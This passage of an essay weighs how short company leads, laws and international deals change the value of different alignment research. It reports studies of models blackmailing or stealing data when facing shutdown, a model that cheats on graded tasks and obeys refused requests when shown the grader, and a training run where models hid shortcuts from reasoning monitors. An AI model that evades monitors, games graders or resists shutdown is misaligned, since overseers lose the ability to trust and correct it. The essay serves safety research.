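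Very powerful AI may arrive before enough political will develops. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for its arrival was around 2028. On November 10, the AI Futures Project said in the title of an update that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027. In *AI 2040*, the deal with China begins only in 2029. Even the strictest treaty does nothing for Y if it arrives two years after the alignment tax peaks. An early explosion also leaves less time to complete the research, which probably hurts ambitious methods more than modest ones.

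Greenblatt has also changed his own estimates. For *AI 2040*, he estimated the risk at about 19% under Plan A, up from 7%, and still about 45% under Plan D. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would therefore reduce the risk by 26 points rather than 38. This makes political will somewhat less valuable than he first thought, but it also means a strong treaty would leave much more of the technical problem unsolved.

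On this evidence, Greenblatt's emphasis on Plans C and D still looks right, though some of it should move from D to C. That shift favours methods that take weeks or a few months over methods that need almost no extra time or resources, but it doesn't yet justify giving most of the field's effort to methods that need a year. Greenblatt doesn't expect something like Plan A, but he thinks it is worth pushing for because verification and strong transparency would help a great deal even if governments carried out the rest badly.

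### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

If political will makes methods with a large alignment tax usable, some researchers might do more good by helping governments than by working on alignment at a company. Akash made this case in *Akash's Shortform* in 2024. He thought competitive pressure was overwhelming the companies' governance teams, while governments were still unsure what to do and therefore open to influence. He wanted many company researchers to spend at least two hours seriously considering leaving, though he did not want all of them to leave.

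Irving now goes further and says that many company safety researchers are wrong to stay, because their employers already have a lot of people like them and each additional one contributes less. If, hypothetically, companies employed 300 safety researchers and governments 30, and doubling either group were equally valuable, one person moving from a company to a government would shrink the company group by a third of a percent and enlarge the government group by more than 3%. For staying to be the better choice, doubling the company group would have to be about ten times as valuable as doubling the government group. Irving concedes that it would probably be bad if everyone left at once.

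He also argues that researchers exaggerate how hard they are to replace. The only person pursuing an idea may feel obliged to stay, but colleagues would probably continue part of the work, and a government could use that person's advice on many subjects.

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving describes what such advice can do. Within days of starting at the institute in 2024, he was helping to get the technical details of the Seoul Commitments right. These are voluntary safety promises by AI companies. He told Reed that some governments listen only to other governments, so findings from METR and Apollo Research were taken more seriously abroad when the institute presented them alongside its own. When he left DeepMind, he believed most good safety research needed a company's resources. He now calls that a "bad take" and says company teams tend to choose from a narrow range of approaches. Companies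 are still the best place for work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or full access to the internals of the newest models.

Irving has a stake in this argument, since he still advises the institute and Resolution is recruiting. Advising a government also doesn't necessarily change how long developers can delay. Britain cannot order an American company to stop training a model. The US government can, but CAISI, its testing body, has little money. A researcher who moves to London may improve the evidence available to the US government without making a year's delay much more likely.

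Greenblatt's plans support the opposite conclusion for some people. If only ten people at a company are trying to put safety measures in place, losing one of them removes a tenth of the effort, so the calculation with 300 researchers does not apply. Insiders might also be the first to see that a dangerous threshold is near and warn everyone else. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the EA Forum, is sympathetic to that idea but doubts that it would work for most employees. Companies are likely to restrict the most important information to senior staff, a whistleblower gets only one chance, and the warning has to be clear enough for outsiders to act on.

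Irving's advice is therefore most convincing for researchers in large teams whose colleagues would carry on without them, and least convincing for the few senior people who can see unreleased models and help decide whether to stop a training run.

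## Which alignment research does each arrangement make worthwhile?

Each arrangement affects both how much time developers have and who has to be convinced that a method works. A company using its own lead time needs to convince only its leaders. Under a law, it has to convince a regulator. Under a treaty, a foreign government that may suspect cheating also has to be convinced. A research project can therefore be more or less valuable under a different arrangement, even if developers have the same amount of time.

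### What a lead of a few months can use

A developer with a three-month lead can only use its pause to apply alignment methods that researchers have already developed, so most of the useful work has to come before the pause.

Model Spec Midtraining is the kind of method that fits. Before showing a model examples of good behaviour, a team led by Chloe Li trains it on invented memos, reports and blog posts about the values its developer wants it to have, as The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* explains. The team tested models in scenarios where an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and could resort to blackmail or data theft. The extra training stage cut harmful behaviour from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another, compared with 14% and 48% for deliberative alignment, a similar method from OpenAI. But the team had not tested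 whether the improvement survives reinforcement learning, which every frontier model undergoes.

Good tests are at least as valuable as good methods. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap for a company with a short lead depends on two kinds of test. In one, researchers deliberately create models with a fault such as scheming, then see whether a method finds and removes it. In the other, they set realistic tasks to find out whether a model is honest and competent enough to take over safety research. For example, they might train a model only on what people knew in 2005 and judge its ideas about AI strategy with hindsight, or ask it to rediscover safety results that a research group has never published. Greenblatt and Larsen think building such tests could be most of the difficulty. A company that started building them only when a pause began might spend the whole pause on them.

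Projects that take years lose most of their value when a company has a lead of only months. For example, Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, that researchers could copy a human brain into a computer within three to five years of having powerful AI. The copied people could then think as fast as AI systems and might do the safety research themselves. Greenblatt calls this plan almost hopeless for a company with such a short lead.

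### What outsiders can check

An industry agreement or a law raises the value of methods whose use and effects an outsider can verify, along with standard tests, audit tools and safety cases. Methods that depend on a developer's private judgement become less valuable, because rivals have no reason to trust that judgement. The best research for a voluntary agreement is on standards that place little burden on developers, while a law can also require burdensome methods.

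Writing a good standard is itself a research problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst practice tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on graded tasks. Outside those tasks, it behaved as well as the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But researchers could get it to do things it normally refused by telling it that it would be graded and showing it the grader.

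An auditor who only asked Hacker Opus for help with a crime would have passed the model. A better standard would require auditors to make each request both with and without signs of grading, but nobody could have written that requirement before someone discovered that the model behaved differently in the two cases.

### Leaving a model's reasoning unpenalised

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. On a long task, the text also serves as the model's memory. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo compares the model to someone who writes a note, forgets everything and later finds the note. To carry out a complicated plot, the model would have to write it down in these notes, where a monitor could read it.

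A model penalised for writing that it plans to cheat can avoid the penalty by cheating without writing about it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that Google accidentally created this incentive in one training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty would have seemed effective to anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone.

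This is one accident at one company, but the mechanism is simple enough that other models probably respond the same way. The 11.2% also shows that the model did not mention every shortcut even without the penalty, so not penalizing the reasoning keeps it informative but does not make it complete.

The tax is small for now. A developer gives up a quick way to tidy its model's reasoning and may have to hide embarrassing passages from customers. The tax could become large if models learned to reason more efficiently in "neuralese", passing numerical states from one step to the next instead of words. Kokotajlo supposes, for the sake of argument, that neuralese would be five times as efficient. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a developer that kept to words would need about 14 months of growth to make up the difference, which is longer than any measured lead between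 American companies.

Developers therefore need a common rule to keep reasoning readable if neuralese, which humans can't read, turns out to be much better. Astral Codex Ten predicts that readable reasoning would survive under Plan A because developers would no longer gain by rushing towards neuralese. An embedded evaluator could check compliance with part of such a rule by inspecting the code that calculates rewards. Indirect pressure on the reasoning is harder to rule out because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training it to give innocent-looking answers can make its reasoning look innocent too. A common rule would make research on this side effect more valuable, along with research on making models rely more on their written reasoning.

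### Restricting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, such as writing code that passed its tests. Restricting it could greatly slow AI development, because recent progress depends so heavily on it. A restriction may still be worth considering because this training can also strengthen behaviors nobody meant to reward.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how this happens. Give every possible answer a score *s* for some trait, such as flattery, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then:

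- change in the average trait = covariance of ω and *s*

Biologists use the same formula, the Price equation, to describe natural selection. The equation has a second term for traits whose scores change during the step. Scores can change this way when researchers measure a trait inside the network instead of in its answers.

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are flattering. A training step multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.06 on average and that of the others by 0.96, because the flattering ones happened to be correct more often. The covariance between flattery and the multiplier is 0.024, so the share of flattering answers rises to 42.4%. If the ratio of the two multipliers stays the same, the share reaches 83% after 20 steps, even though nobody rewarded flattery.

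Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small model with half a billion parameters. The model answered four-option arithmetic questions, each accompanied by another person's suggestion, and earned a reward only for correct answers. After 100 updates, versions trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Following suggestions makes sense for a model that can't do the sums, since it would be right at least half the time, compared with a quarter of the time by guessing.

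The formula closely matched the measured changes, but using it requires the model's probabilities from both before and after the step, so it can describe how a trait spread only after it has happened. Developers could still use it to notice an unwanted trait early in a long run, if they had thought to measure that trait.

A larger worry is that the training teaches models to pursue reward itself, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes from ordinary cheating. A reward-seeking model works out what would earn a high reward and does that. It may still behave well, for example by deciding not to fake a test result because a grader would probably catch it.

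Meinke worked on Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues published on December 3. Their framework measures which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer has enough computing for 10,000 successful attempts. If it spreads them over ten kinds of task, training reinforces each task's own method 1,000 times. If it spreads them over 1,000 kinds, training reinforces each method only ten times, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards could gain from all 10,000 attempts. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

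Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, or the effect may be peculiar to o3, but two models are too few to tell.

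If the prediction about variety is right, the tax is awkward, because variety is also what makes a model useful for many kinds of work. Developers could restrict reinforcement learning in milder and stricter ways:

- They could remove practice tasks that a model can solve only by cheating. Kokotajlo says companies already do some of this, but that racing keeps it from being a top priority. The tax is staff time and perhaps some delay.
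- They could limit the variety of tasks, at the cost of a less versatile model.
- They could cap the total amount of training, which would directly give up capability.

A short lead leaves enough time for the first, and Hacker Opus suggests it would help. The other two need a law or a treaty, and inspectors would need a way to count tasks even though developers can split, merge or relabel them.

Some alternatives with a smaller alignment tax might make strict limits unnecessary. OpenAI mixed a small share of tasks rewarding honesty, fairness and similar traits into its usual training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. But a reward-seeking model would also learn to look honest on anything resembling a graded test, so benchmark scores cannot show whether the model became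 more honest or only learned to look honest when tested.

Developers could also improve the model before reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates a "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which the starting point strongly influences what training amplifies. The Price equation gives a reason to expect this, since a trait that never appears in any answer cannot spread. Methods like Li's might therefore provide some of the benefit of a restriction for a much smaller alignment tax, if they make bad habits rare enough at the start.

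### Proofs about software, and their limits for AI

A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody tried. A small checking program verifies each step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof. That makes proofs attractive to regulators and rival governments.

Until recently, the tax of formal verification was too large for most software. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before it could prove these properties.

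One of these proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or other faults. A person also has to check that the proven property is the one that matters.

These limits are much worse for an AI system's behaviour. Deception is harder to define exactly than a memory error, because it depends on what the operator believes and on facts about the world. A neural network's behaviour also comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so there is no design to reason from. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that small changes to an image will not alter the label a network gives it, but this is very far from proving that a network is honest.

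Proofs are still worth pursuing under every arrangement, because they can protect the software around an AI. They could secure the servers that store its weights or the devices that inspectors would install in foreign data centres. Given the Anthropic results, a company with a short lead might now have time for some of this work. A guarantee about the AI itself would probably require a different kind of AI, which would need a much longer delay to develop.

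### The AI 2040 alignment roadmap

Kokotajlo describes how alignment researchers would use the decade that Plan A gives them:

1. Developers monitor their models closely enough to get useful work from them even if they are misaligned.
2. Researchers study the models' faults, change the training and try again. They use interpretability to see what each change did, and may redesign the models to be easier to read. Kokotajlo thinks that a couple of years and a huge investment could produce models at the level of top human experts that are honest in every situation anyone has tested.
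3. Developers put vast numbers of these models to work on alignment. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them thinking at 100 times human speed for a few years.
4. The models develop new mathematics and new designs, so that researchers can prove that a system will behave as intended. It might combine a neural network with something more transparent.
5. A trusted system designs its successor, which designs the next, until the chain reaches superintelligence. If the fourth step fails, governments extend the pause.

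If the time is cut to six months, the second step suffers first. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. Six months might allow one such restart, but it would leave little time to clean the training data thoroughly or check whether an apparent fix had only taught the model to hide the fault.

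AI labour makes up for some of the loss. In one estimate, Greenblatt assumes that if AI multiplies the speed of AI research by *x*, it multiplies the speed of safety research by *x* to the power of 0.6. Larsen guesses that *x* will be between 5 and 100 when models are just good enough for a handoff. Six months would then produce as much safety research as 16 months to eight years would without the speedup. The upper figure is probably too high, because Greenblatt expects safety research to fall further behind as models improve, and because adding researchers does not shorten training runs.

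Under a short lead, the third, fourth and fifth steps would still happen, but only after the handoff, when humans could no longer follow the work. Under Plan A, people could still discover during the third step that the models were less honest than they seemed and go back to the second, a chance that a company would lose by handing over its research.

Kokotajlo thinks human researchers working alone would probably fail even with ten years, so the plan depends on its second step producing AI researchers that really are trying to help. He reports that people at MIRI expect the plan to fail at that step, because somebody will approve models that only seem aligned. If they are right, the most valuable research in the early 2030s would be on how to distinguish those models from aligned ones.

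### Interpretability and theory

Deep interpretability, which tries to explain how a network reaches its answers, benefits greatly from a ten-year deal. One obstacle is superposition, in which a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who argues that superposition is much rarer than researchers believed. In Cammarata's audit of one 32-billion-parameter model, about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures.

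If this holds up, interpretability may need less time than its supporters feared, so parts of it could become useful within a shorter delay. But knowing what each neuron does is not the same as knowing what they do together. Africa calls the most optimistic version of the claim highly speculative.

Theory also benefits from a long deal, because one result often depends on another. In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader pointed out that theoretical work by groups such as MIRI needs hardly any computing power, so a deal could restrict chips severely without slowing it. Another wanted to use a longer halt to make people more intelligent before they tried to solve alignment. Kokotajlo replied that a large increase across the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years. Waiting for people to become more intelligent makes sense, if at all, only under a halt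 like MIRI's.

Under Plan A, as *total research transparency would be nice* notes, each side could work on the safety of its own systems without fearing that the other was cutting corners. But the first commenter thought the plan's open publication of research would probably spread an algorithm efficient enough to create superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for sharing such discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases. The disagreement matters most for research into new designs, because a search for safer kinds of AI may also find more powerful ones.

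### A different kind of AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without trying to change it. It has no goals of its own and takes no actions. One part proposes theories that could explain the available data, and the other answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

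Scientist AI's averaging across theories is meant to make it cautious. In an invented example, someone asks whether releasing a new microbe would cause serious harm. A theory with a probability of 60% predicts no chance of harm, one with 30% predicts a 1% chance, and one with 10% predicts a 50% chance. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would call the release safe. Scientist AI would answer 5.3%, almost all of it from the least probable theory, and a user who accepted risks of up to 1% would not release the microbe.

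The size of the tax depends on how developers use Scientist AI. As a guardrail, it would estimate the danger of each action an ordinary AI agent proposed and block the risky ones. If every check took as much computing as the action, running costs would double, though checking only the most consequential actions would cost far less. Replacing agents altogether would be much more expensive, because customers pay for systems that can work alone for a day. A company that sold only Scientist AI would lose those customers unless its rivals had to follow the same rule.

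Even under such a rule, someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then taking that action. Governments would therefore also have to regulate the software built around the system.

Bengio's paper is a research plan and has no results from a complete system. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of designs. Each has a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of safety, and a verifier that proves the AI's outputs meet the definition within that model.

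The 2026 progress on software proofs mainly helps with the verifier. The other two parts, the world model and the definition of harm, are comparatively easy for a software library, because a programming language has exact rules and a memory error is simple to define. Nobody has an accurate enough world model or a complete enough definition of harm for an AI that advises a government or runs a laboratory. Better verifiers make these designs more plausible, but the missing parts seem to need years of work, so a developer relying on a lead of months should not count on these designs.

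### Secrecy and very large budgets

A government project could support research that is too dangerous to publish. Its researchers might study how an attacker could give a model a secret loyalty, or try to defeat the devices that would verify compliance with a treaty. A company could do some of this work, but it would have less protection against spies and might not have access to what intelligence agencies know.

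A government could also pay for experiments at full scale. Companies normally test safety methods on smaller models because they cannot afford to train a frontier model twice. Alexander guesses $25–75 billion for one run, so training two copies that differed only in their reinforcement learning would cost $50–150 billion. An Apollo-sized budget could just about cover that in a year. Researchers would learn more about the drawbacks and benefits of restricting reinforcement learning from this comparison than from any number of experiments on toy models.

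Such a budget also makes brain emulation a less remote possibility. Greenblatt thinks it might take trillions of dollars and emergency government powers, and would still be very hard to finish within the one to three years a government might secure.

Research that depends on outside criticism would suffer, because independent teams could not repeat classified experiments and academics could not look for flaws in secret safety cases. To get reliable results, a project would have to reproduce that criticism internally, for example by giving rival teams separate leaders and rewarding them for finding one another's mistakes.

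| Arrangement | Research that gains value | Research that loses value |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of months | Methods ready to apply, tests built in advance, preparation for handoff | New designs, brain emulation, anything that needs repeated retraining |
| Company agreement | Cheap standards, shared tests, audit tools | Costly methods, and methods that rivals cannot check |
| Binding law | Safety cases, rules on readable reasoning, measurable limits on reinforcement learning | Methods that rest on a developer's private judgement |
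| Ten-year deal between states | Deep interpretability, theory, Scientist AI, verification | Makeshift preparation for a quick handoff |
| Government project | Secret research on attacks, full-scale comparisons of training methods | Work that depends on publication and outside criticism |
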